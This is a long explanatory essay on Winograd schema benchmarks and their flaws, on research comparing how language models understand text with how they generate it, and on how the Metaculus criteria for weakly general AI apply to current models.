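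*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that GPT-3, given no examples, scored 88.3% on WSC273 but 70.2% on the newer WinoGrande, 18 points lower. Its WinoGrande score rose to 73.2% with one example and 77.7% with several. Either WSC273 was too easy or WinoGrande was unfair in places, and there is evidence for both.

The gap narrowed quickly. Kocijan and colleagues list fine-tuned systems at 84.6% and 89.4% in 2020 and at 91.3% in 2021. With 1,767 test questions, the last score has a margin of error of 1.3 points, so it is close to the human figure but still below it. Among general models without fine-tuning, GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, according to Gevers and colleagues. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (November 2025) describes WinoGrande as less challenging for large models than its designers had expected.

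Kocijan and colleagues argue that many WinoGrande questions are not Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves recently, which a web search can settle. In another, a waiter could not cover the round tables with the square tablecloths because the blank "were square", so the sentence contains the answer. A third, about a duel with knives, is hard for anyone to follow. Gevers and colleagues checked the validation set and rejected 82 of its 1,267 questions for faults such as bad grammar or a word association that gives away the answer. They had doubts about 22 more. That is about 6 to 8% of the set, which is less than "many" suggests but as large as the human error rate. The last few points of a WinoGrande score may therefore depend more on flaws in the questions than on the ability of whoever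 answers them.

A more serious flaw is that AFLITE often deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which removed the main protection that Winograd schemas offer. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%.

### Scoring by pairs and without task training

Elazar and colleagues measured how much those missing twins affected the score. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole WinoGrande validation set and 71.5% on the 568 sentences that still had a twin, so it got about 84% of the unpaired ones right. The filtered set still contained shortcuts, especially in sentences whose twin the filter had removed.

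Scoring by pairs lowered the WinoGrande result by another 13 points and the WSC273 result from 89.7% to 79.4%. Elazar and colleagues read these drops as a sign that the usual scores are inflated. That reading is too strong for WSC273, because a model that used no shortcuts and made its mistakes at random would also drop from 89.7% to about 80% when a pair counts only if both answers are right. People's scores would fall for the same reason.

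Elazar and colleagues also object to fine-tuning. In one WSC273 sentence, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. A training question in WinoGrande compares a steel property with a wooden one, and its answer identifies which was harder. A model might learn the fact about steel from that question, in which case the test would measure what it learned from 40,000 similar puzzles instead of what it already knew. They argue that nobody could teach common sense this way because there are far too many facts. When they trained models on increasing amounts of WinoGrande, accuracy rose very slowly after the first couple of thousand questions.

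So they tested models with no such training. BERT and similar models fill in blanks and can't easily compare candidates of different lengths, so the test reverses each question. It replaces the pronoun with the correct candidate and blanks out the key word, and the model chooses whether the trophy is too "large" or too "small". On WinoGrande, every model did worse than guessing on pairs, and the best of them, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 20.8%. A model trained on the reversed questions did better on them than its counterpart did on the originals, so the question format does not explain the low scores.

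*Back to Square One* concludes that all the models it considers perform at random, but this is true only on WinoGrande. On WSC273 without the 37 marked sentences, ALBERT-xxlarge got 54.8% of pairs right and RoBERTa-large 42.5%, well above the 25% expected by chance. Elazar and colleagues give WinoGrande more weight because it has fewer leaks, but they allow that its stilted sentences ("I bought a steel property…") may have lowered the models' scores. They also found that ALBERT improved sharply after only 500 training examples. That is too few to teach it much about the world, so it may already have had some of the knowledge and needed to learn how to apply it.

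Kocijan and colleagues note that this analysis does not cover the later successes of models without supervised training. GPT-3, the relevant case for judging proto-AGI, scored 70.2% on WinoGrande with no examples, which is far above chance.

### Looking for test questions in the training data

The challenge depended on the answers staying off the web, but the schemas became famous, and websites and papers quoted them for years. Gevers and colleagues cite counts showing that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the set's sentences, and that the Pile, another collection, contains around 30%. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, reports overlaps for 70 of 104 Winograd questions. OpenAI's check on GPT-3 flagged 45% of its Winograd questions, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a drop of only 2.6% on the unflagged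 ones.

Emami and colleagues offer an explanation for why so much contamination has so little effect. For each test question, they searched the training text for sentences in which the same two verb phrases occur in the same order within ten words of each other, and ranked the matches by similarity. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", they found an exact copy. But a copy leaves the pronoun as ambiguous as in the test, so memorising it doesn't help unless the answer appears beside it. A sentence like "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" is less similar but much more helpful, because "she" can only be Melissa.

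Their accuracy figures loosely fit this account. BERT correctly answered 79.2% of the WSC273 questions that had a match and 69.5% of those that didn't. RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text, had matches for all but 21 questions. It scored 91.7% on questions with a match and 85.7% on the rest, but that gap amounts to about one question, since it missed three of the 21 and the higher rate would predict about two misses. At the strictest similarity threshold, where exact copies are common, RoBERTa did no better on questions with matches. Emami and colleagues also warn that the questions with matches may be easier.

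The helpful kind of match may not be contamination. If a model reads about Tom and Melissa and then works out who was too heavy in a new sentence, it has learned something about lifting from a description, as people learn much of what they know.

WinoGrande is much less contaminated. Its test answers are private, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports little overlap between its questions and a web corpus of 100 billion tokens. Gevers and colleagues found 22 of the validation questions in the training data of LLaMA 1, an early model from Meta, mostly because academic papers had quoted them, but the model did not do significantly better on those questions. Contamination is harder to rule out for recent models, because the validation answers are public and a developer could have used them in a later stage of training that no search of web text would reveal.

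### Asking for an explanation

Someone who uses common sense to answer a Winograd question should be able to explain the answer. *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) turns this idea into a test in which models must distinguish good reasons from bad ones. The researchers asked five people to explain the answer to each WSC273 question and kept the 992 explanations that at least four out of five other people accepted. They added reasons that people had given for the twin sentence, which are usually wrong for this one, and reasons written by GPT-2. For "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", one GPT-2 reason was that the worm is a common name for a variety of fish. After another round of human voting, they had 2,865 reasons that were clearly good or clearly bad.

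The best model without training on the task was RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande. It answered 87.6% of the WSC273 questions correctly. It correctly labeled 58.2% of the reasons as good or bad, compared with the 55.7% it would have scored by calling every reason bad.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the test was hard for a model of that kind. Zhang and colleagues joined each reason to its question and classified the reason by the probability the model gave the whole text, using the same cut-off for every question. Probability also depends on wording, so a smooth but false sentence could easily be more probable than "Hungry staff tend to eat", which is one of the good human reasons. Training the models on the task raised the best score to 77.8%, but that score may be too high, because most of GPT-2's reasons were bad and a model could gain points just by recognising GPT-2's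 style.

Kocijan and colleagues said in 2022, based on two later collections of explanations, WinoLogic and E-WinoGrande, that models which resolve the pronoun still seemed unable to identify the right explanation. None of this work tests whether a model can write its own explanation. Grading written explanations needs a human judge, and the challenge was invented partly to avoid human judges. The test would also need new sentences, since hundreds of articles have already discussed the trophy and the suitcase.

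### Rewording the questions

A model that uses common sense to work out why the trophy does not fit should do about as well when the sentence is reworded. Gevers and colleagues reworded the WinoGrande validation set so that the blank comes at the end of each sentence. Five language models drafted the new versions, and the researchers picked the best one and corrected 433 by hand. They did the same for samples of 100 questions from WSC273 and from WinoGrande's test set. The table shows some of the results.

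| Model | WinoGrande | Reworded | WSC273 sample | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77% | 67% | 91% | 68% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% | 79% | 49% |

Every model did worse on the reworded validation set. Accuracy fell most on WSC273, as one would expect if the models had seen its sentences before. But memorisation cannot fully explain the drops. Pythia's training text contains none of the WinoGrande validation questions, yet as Pythia models grow from 1 to 12 billion parameters, their accuracy on the original wording rises from 54% to 63% while their accuracy on the new wording stays at 52 or 53%.

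Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates models' reasoning, but their experiment changed both the questions and the scoring. The original questions used partial scoring, which measures the probability of the words after the blank. The new questions end with the blank, so the score is the probability of the candidate itself. This brings back the bias towards common words that Trinh and Le had found in full scoring. Gevers and colleagues consider the new score better because partial scoring can reward a continuation that merely sounds natural, but they accept that the change in scoring could explain the drop. Another sign that the procedure matters a lot is that Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original questions in their runs, while they cite a published figure of 83.7%.

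The models are also fairly small or old, and the study gives no human score on the new sentences. The result is a good reason to distrust a WinoGrande score that nobody has checked against rewording, but it is weaker evidence that the models lack the knowledge. Asking a current model both wordings as plain questions would remove the scoring problem.

New questions can also introduce new shortcuts. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, a literal translation of one question contained a grammatical cue that gave away the answer, so the human translator had to rephrase it.

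Another option is to test models on pronouns in sentences people have already written. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), which studies models that do well on Winograd schemas, calls it crucial to read such scores alongside results on varied, naturally occurring text. In 2020, Emami and colleagues did something similar with 64,301 pronoun problems from Reddit comments, which were not in the training data of the models they tested. RoBERTa scored 91.2% on WSC273 and 76.6% on the Reddit problems, and it did no better on the ones that resembled its training text. Reddit comments are messier than Levesque's sentences, so a human score on the same problems would show how much of that 15-point drop is due to the model.

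## Testing whether comprehension carries over into generated text

The condition covers both reading, which a Winograd test measures, and writing. A model that does both well may not use the same mechanism to resolve pronouns and to keep its own stories consistent, because the two tasks depend on the same probabilities in different ways.

### Ranking two sentences and writing a page

A Winograd score depends only on which of two versions the model gives the higher probability, even if the difference is slight, but the quality of generated text depends on how the model spreads its probability over everything it might write. The program draws each token at random, so acceptable continuations need to hold nearly all the probability at every step. In ordinary sampling, a bad token stays in the text and influences everything after it.

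*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model learned to recognize correct answers but not to generate them. The task was to find Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. After training, Pythia-1B, a small model, accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones but could not produce a single correct route, even for the networks it had trained on. Each route was scored by how much training had raised its probability, so a correct route could score higher than an incorrect one and still be very unlikely to be generated.

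Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general relation between judging and generating. They take an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it sorts wrongly, then the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

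Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which is usually small after training on text. For someone's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term is tiny. A model that misjudges 10% of such statements will therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them. A model that judges statements accurately may still write many false ones, because the bound sets only a minimum error rate.

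People can recognise more than they can recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares models to people in this respect and tests the comparison by teaching models invented facts. The models could verify facts that they could not generate, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. If this holds for common sense, the gap between verifying and generating should be narrow for things that appear often in the training text, such as suitcases, and wider for rarer subjects.

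### How small errors add up

Suppose that a text takes 100 steps, that every step must be right, and that each is right with the same probability $p$, regardless of what happened before. The chance of a flawless text is $p^{100}$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$:

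$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Steps until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step is hard to detect on a one-step test, but over a long text a model with the lower accuracy usually fails and one with the higher accuracy usually succeeds.

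The same arithmetic underestimates people. Someone who answers 92.1% of Winograd questions correctly would get through a story with 30 such choices without an error only about 8% of the time, yet people seldom lose track of who is who in their own stories. They avoid sentences they are unsure of and reread what they have written. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats steps as independent, equally reliable and impossible to repair.

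Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as the words came up one at a time. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Reliability fell partly because the text grew longer and partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped, and larger models were just as vulnerable. So if mistakes aren't corrected, a long text can be less reliable than the table predicts.

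Models trained to reason step by step before answering, however, were unaffected by planted errors, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. When the models had to do all the additions in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, against 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could not get past six steps. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 9,800 steps.

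Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, added repair at every step. They split a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to a separate call to a model. For each move, their program collects answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of any other. If there is a single rival wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

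$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of making every move correctly, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The system finished the puzzle without an error. Voting works here because each move has one right answer, so the program can count matching answers. Two good continuations of a story rarely match, and choosing the more popular one would not make the story more consistent.

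*Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a method for repairing generated text that goes back over a window of recent tokens and replaces some of them. This can fix a mistake in the last sentence, but if that sentence contradicts something 20 pages earlier, the earlier passage is outside the window. Similarly, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the usefulness of programs that check a text as the model writes it depends on whether they can check each constraint locally.

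Prose is also more forgiving than a sum. A slightly odd adjective does no lasting harm, whereas giving a line to the wrong sister may ruin a chapter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into the formula by separating $k$ key tokens from the rest of an $n$-token text:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Their key tokens include factual claims and points of co-reference, where a reader must be able to tell who or what is meant, and Winograd knowledge matters at these tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% risk of error, and no risk elsewhere, the chance that the whole text is correct is 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, that chance still falls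 exponentially with length, only more slowly. Their stronger claim, that reliability may stop falling with length, requires the number of key tokens to level off, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their formula together.

### Why reading the text is not enough

The writer Sarah Constantin noticed in 2019 that GPT-2's samples looked completely normal when she skimmed them but didn't make sense when she concentrated. In a *Lord of the Rings* pastiche, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In another sample, scientists reconstruct John F. Kennedy's brain using tissue from his chest. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when asked to look for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test against "humans on autopilot". Readers may also repair small contradictions without noticing, which would make the text seem more coherent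 than it is.

Readers can miss most of the contradictions in a story even when they are looking for them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate contradictions and paid two professional web novelists to find them. The novelists found 17%. An automated checker built on a language model found 55%, and 88% of the contradictions it reported were real. The novelists earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so they were reading quickly, but few people who judge a model's prose read more carefully.

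### Five tests on one story

A better check is to ask for a story with facts that someone can verify. Suppose we ask a model for 3,000 words about two sisters, Ana and Ruth, clearing out their late father's unheated house. Ruth's right wrist is broken. Ana finds a letter and hides it in a blue suitcase, and Ruth must not learn about the letter until the last page. Somewhere in the middle, the model writes, "Ana gave Ruth her coat because she was cold." With these details, we can test each of the abilities that real coupling requires.

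1. **Tracking people and objects across pages.** List the facts that have to hold, such as the broken wrist and where the letter and the coat are, and check every scene against the list. The story fails if Ruth carries a wardrobe downstairs in both arms.
2. **Answering questions about its own text.** Ask who was cold, and what Ruth thinks is in the suitcase when she offers to carry it. "Clothes" would be a good answer. "The letter" confuses what the reader knows with what Ruth knows.
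3. **Explaining its choices.** Ask why Ana gave her coat away. Then change "cold" to "too warm" and have the model rewrite the next paragraph. If Ruth's shivering was the reason, it should disappear, and Ana should now be the one who was uncomfortable.
4. **Keeping to an instruction.** Check whether Ruth mentions the letter early. A hidden letter invites an early discovery, so the instruction pulls against the most likely continuation.
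5. **Memory beyond the prompt.** A week later, open a new session without pasting in the story and ask for a sequel in which Ruth unpacks the blue suitcase. A bare language model cannot pass, because the story is neither in its prompt nor in its parameters. A system that saved notes might.

Changing "cold" to "too warm" makes the coat sentence a Winograd schema. A model could identify "she" correctly in both versions and still describe the wrong sister as shivering in the next paragraph. A Winograd score would not measure that error. One story is too little evidence, so the tests need many stories, and one unified system has to pass all five tests.

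### Contradictions in long stories

Li and colleagues ran a large-scale test similar to the tracking test. They wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, collected stories from a range of systems and used their checker to look for contradictions. The contradictions included a Victorian lady with an iPhone and a patient whose name differed between his file and his identity card.

GPT-5 did best, with 0.09 detected contradictions per story, or roughly one in every eleven stories, at an average length of about 9,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 in stories of about the same length. The older GPT-4o also averaged 0.09, but its stories were only about 1,200 words long, so its rate per word was six times GPT-5's. If the checker misses as many natural contradictions as planted ones, and raises as many false alarms, GPT-5's true figure is nearer 0.15. This is far better than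 GPT-2, which gave its unicorns one horn in one sentence and four in the next. However, the comparison includes no human-written stories, so it cannot establish whether GPT-5 is at human level.

Contradictions about places and dates appear, on average, about 30% of the story's length after the original fact, compared with about 5% for confusions of narrative perspective. The long gaps suggest that the models lose track of established facts rather than write bad sentences. In the two models that Li and colleagues examined, passages with errors also had 12% and 19% higher entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A system could use a rise in entropy as a signal to stop and reread.

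### Writing well and understanding poorly

Pythia-1B could judge routes but not produce them, and some models have the opposite problem. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models trained to reproduce expert writing can become better at producing it than at understanding it, whereas people normally need to understand it first. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house. When asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

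The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. On 10 of them, at least one of the models beat people at writing an answer but did worse than people at picking the right one from a list. GPT-4 always chose the correct summary of an article when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The models also made frequent mistakes when answering questions about passages they had written, and people did better on the same questions. The researchers assumed, without testing, that people would be nearly perfect on their own writing. Crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for their length and elegance, which make it easy to overrate a text.

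Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap between explaining a concept and using it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow a few predictable patterns, so someone who defines a concept clearly has almost certainly understood it. An exam result does not support the same conclusion about a model if the model can misunderstand in ways that no person would. They call this appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages.

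Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also got about 27% of the classification questions wrong, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because it doubles the figure so that guessing scores 100%. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors, but they based this on examples of the failures and not on a human test group. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one.

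The self-consistency test addresses more directly whether comprehension and generation are coupled. A model writes an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judges its own text in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the writing tasks, about the same as its non-reasoning counterpart.

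In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reasoning models correctly answered almost every question about what characters in a story believe and gave proper reasons, although they missed some double bluffs. Claude, with reasoning switched on, answered every question correctly on one group of stories. GPT-4's mistake about the house designs is therefore poor evidence about newer models. But the stories came from psychological tests, so the study does not show that the models would do as well on 9,000 words of their own writing.

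Small models still often get much simpler questions wrong. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) reports that when an object could be in any of 15 places, GPT-4.1-nano was right only 38% to 44% of the time about where it was or where characters believed it to be. The model did no better on the object's actual location than on what one character thought another believed. The difficulty was following one object through a long story, which is the first of the five tests.

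### Whether a failed answer shows missing knowledge

Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, raised an objection that applies to all these failures: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A language model continues its prompt, so if the prompt resembles a text in which someone gets things wrong, the most likely continuation may be a wrong answer. Random sampling can also pick a poor token even when the model gave a better one a high probability. Gwern took the blame for GPT-3's failures because another prompt or other settings usually worked.

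A wrong answer in generated text does not prove that the model lacks the right one. In one user's conversation with GPT-3, the model was playing Stephen Hawking and had him say that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies in total. It then wrote the user's next line too, which corrected Hawking and gave the answer as three.

A correct answer proves less when it is easy to get by luck. On an open question with thousands of possible wrong answers, even three correct replies in ten suggest some knowledge. A Winograd question has only two options, so someone who tries ten prompts on a model that guesses will get at least one right answer 99.9% of the time. The person choosing the prompt also usually knows the answer, and may keep adjusting the prompt until the model gives it.

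A prompt that fixes one failure may cause others. A GPT-3 user found a prompt that got the model to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense questions instead of making up an answer. Ernest Davis tried a version that also allowed "I don't know" and reported every question he ran. GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" to some sensible questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. When he tried some of those easy questions with the original prompt, it gave wrong answers.

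Gwern's point is a good reply to anyone who concludes from a few bad samples that a model knows nothing about cookies or coats. It is a much weaker defence against the tests of coupling, which measure whether the model uses its knowledge without someone finding the right prompt for it. If Ruth lifts a wardrobe with a broken wrist in one story out of three, the model has failed the test, even though it may well know about wrists.

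### The 2020 proposal to build on a language model

A model with unreliable output could still be a useful part of a larger system. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning, but said they might end up as sub-systems in an AGI. The 2020 proposal for building AGI using language models described how such a system might work. Its premise was that a model first improves its predictions by learning spelling and grammar. Once those are nearly perfect, it can improve further only by getting better at logic and understanding how the world works. Anyone could then use that knowledge by describing a situation and asking the model what happens next.

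The proposal added the parts that turn a predictor into an agent. Someone gives the system a goal, such as acquiring paperclips. The language model lists possible actions and estimates how many paperclips each would bring. A search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, explores sequences of those actions and picks the most promising. The model then breaks the chosen action into smaller steps and translates them into code, commands or keypresses. Other components convert images and web pages into text, and the system's memory is a written summary that the model updates and prunes. The proposal was a thought experiment because GPT-3's picture of the world was not good enough. Its riskiest stated assumption was that larger models would have a better one.

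Later systems gained most of these parts, though seldom in the form the proposal described. Meyerson and colleagues split a puzzle into steps and pass its state from one model call to the next. Arbuzov and colleagues cite reasoning systems that run Python code at uncertain points, and a tree search that raised GPT-4's success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. Many models now take images as input without first converting them to text. The largest departure from the proposal is that developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model itself to reason and act, instead of relying on an outside search program to choose what to do.

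The evidence is least encouraging for memory. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DOME, a story-writing system with an outline and a memory, averaged 0.84 contradictions per story, far more than GPT-5 without such additions. Differences between the underlying models may explain much of this gap.

An agent of this kind constantly reads its own earlier text, so a gap between writing and understanding does more damage there than in a single story. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* describes one way such a gap can arise. Its method combines three readings of a story into a single account, which recovers facts that one reading misses but can lose track of who was present at each event. In the wrong answers that the researchers inspected, the model typically gave the place where a different character last knew the object to be. An agent whose notes lost the same detail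 would still have a record of the letter and the suitcase, but not of Ruth's absence from the room.

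## Applying the Metaculus criteria for weakly general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus has had a formal definition of something close to proto-AGI since January 2020, and it includes a Winograd score. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a user, Anthony (2020), asked when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI system and listed four tests that it would have to pass. The list is far more exact than the arguments about proto-AGI because a forecasting question needs an outcome that someone can check. A model that can only resolve pronouns and write coherently would clearly pass only one of the four tests.

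### The tests and the rules for judging them

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early version of the wording. One system must be able to do all of the following:

1. Pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard needed for the silver prize in the Loebner competition.
2. Score at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande or a comparable set on which people score 90% or more.
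3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 this took a score of 600.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game about an explorer in an underground maze of ladders, keys and traps. It is notoriously hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player has to make many correct moves before scoring any points.

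The question describes all four tests as easy for "a typical college-educated human". This slightly overstates typical ability, because one test requires a score at the 75th percentile, which three-quarters of students don't reach.

The system must also be "unified", meaning it should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a Winograd or SAT question, for example, or to report its progress while playing the Atari game. This rule excludes a bundle of specialized programs, each built for one test. Without it, a developer could have combined a fine-tuned pronoun solver with an Atari program and claimed to pass half the tests.

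The question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that passes or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later.

The early wording also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on a large part of the web has very probably seen more, and outsiders could hardly check the number. Later versions of the question omit this limit.

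### What the hypothetical model would pass

A model with human-level pronoun resolution would pass the Winograd test, because the 90% threshold is slightly below the human score on WinoGrande. The choice of questions matters, though, since GPT-3 nearly reached 90% on WSC273 but fell well short on WinoGrande. WSC273 would be hard to call "robust" because its answers are widely available online.

Coherent writing helps with the Turing test, because a model that contradicts itself reveals that it is a machine. But the judge in a conversation chooses the subject and can change it at any moment, while a model writing a story is not interrupted.

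The SAT criterion requires vision, which a text-only model lacks, and mathematics, which neither Winograd performance nor coherent generation measures. Montezuma's Revenge also requires vision, as well as learning by acting. A player who misses a jump has to try something different next time. A language model with fixed parameters can carry a lesson forward only as text in its prompt, and GPT-3's 2,048-token context window would not have held much of 100 hours of play.

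The unified-system rule is easier for the hypothetical model to satisfy, since the same network resolves the pronoun and can explain its answer in writing. RoBERTa could not have explained its answers.

Some people would call a model AGI even if it didn't meet all of these criteria. The researcher Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did as well as an educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. He was confident that a specially tuned version could pass every test except playing Montezuma's Revenge, for which he thought GPT-4 chose moves too slowly. A participant in the discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible* said it would be amusing if a text-based system failed only on the technicality of not playing that game.

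### Why the Turing test may be the hardest of the four

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. The other three tests are fixed in advance. If a model is weak on one kind of Winograd question, and that kind makes up 5% of the set, the weakness lowers its score by at most five percentage points. In a Turing test, a judge who finds a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it.

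The post reconstructs the format from archived pages about the competition up to 2018. The finals had four judges, four programs, four humans and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes by instant message, so each program faced 100 minutes of questioning. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. An earlier selection stage used 20 preset questions with no follow-up, and the post's author thought that a suitably tuned GPT-4 could probably pass for human at that stage. The finals would be harder, since in the author's experience even an inexperienced judge could usually tell a program from a person within two minutes.

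The post also points out that a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If a program is truly indistinguishable from a person, each judge is in effect tossing a coin, and the chance of fooling at least two of the four is

$$1 - \frac{1 + 4}{16} = \frac{11}{16} \approx 69\%$$

Such a program would fail almost one contest in three. The Metaculus criterion requires a system to pass "reliably", so a strict reader could demand either several contests or a program that seems more human than the human contestants.

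To seem human, a system may also have to hide its abilities, which was one of Levesque's complaints about the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* quotes Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, on how a chatbot should respond if a judge asks for the population of Norway. An exact answer is useful but suspicious, and "no idea" is more convincing. A system that answers as helpfully as it can would therefore fail without some retuning, although the post predicts that the retuning would be fairly easy.

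When the post appeared in May 2023, the Metaculus forecast implied a 25% chance of a qualifying system by July 2024, which the author found hard to imagine. One commenter suggested imagining full automation of AI research instead, since that would soon produce a system able to win silver. The author replied that this was even harder to imagine by that date. The question was still open after July 2024.

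No program can win the Loebner silver medal now. The competition was last held in 2019, in a format without judges, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as ambiguous. The criterion therefore refers to an equivalent contest, and people can disagree about what is equivalent. Metaculus administrators partly settled this when they noted that Loebner judges had asked chatbots Winograd schemas and concluded that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. Under that ruling, Winograd schemas can appear in the judges' questions as well as in their own benchmark.

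The ruling makes it doubtful that the best-known result counts. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* describes a March 2025 study in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. At that rate, it would fool at least two of four judges in about 94% of contests. But the conversations lasted five minutes, and the judges were students and paid online participants. The result shows that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in casual conversation, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could fool an expert who had 25 minutes and knew where language models tend to fail.

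### Ethan Mollick's count of three out of four

On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he considered the Turing test passed by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4, leaving only the Atari game.

The count is a reasonable rough picture of progress but too lenient a reading of the rules. GPT-3 scored below 90% on both WSC273 and WinoGrande, and GPT-4 fell just short on WinoGrande. The system that passed 90% on WinoGrande in 2021 was fine-tuned, so the unified-system rule would probably exclude it. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so none of them is likely to fail the Winograd test.

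The SAT credit is safer. Language models have since performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Briefly also notes, so they can clearly do school mathematics. The criterion also requires them to work only from page images, which current models can read.

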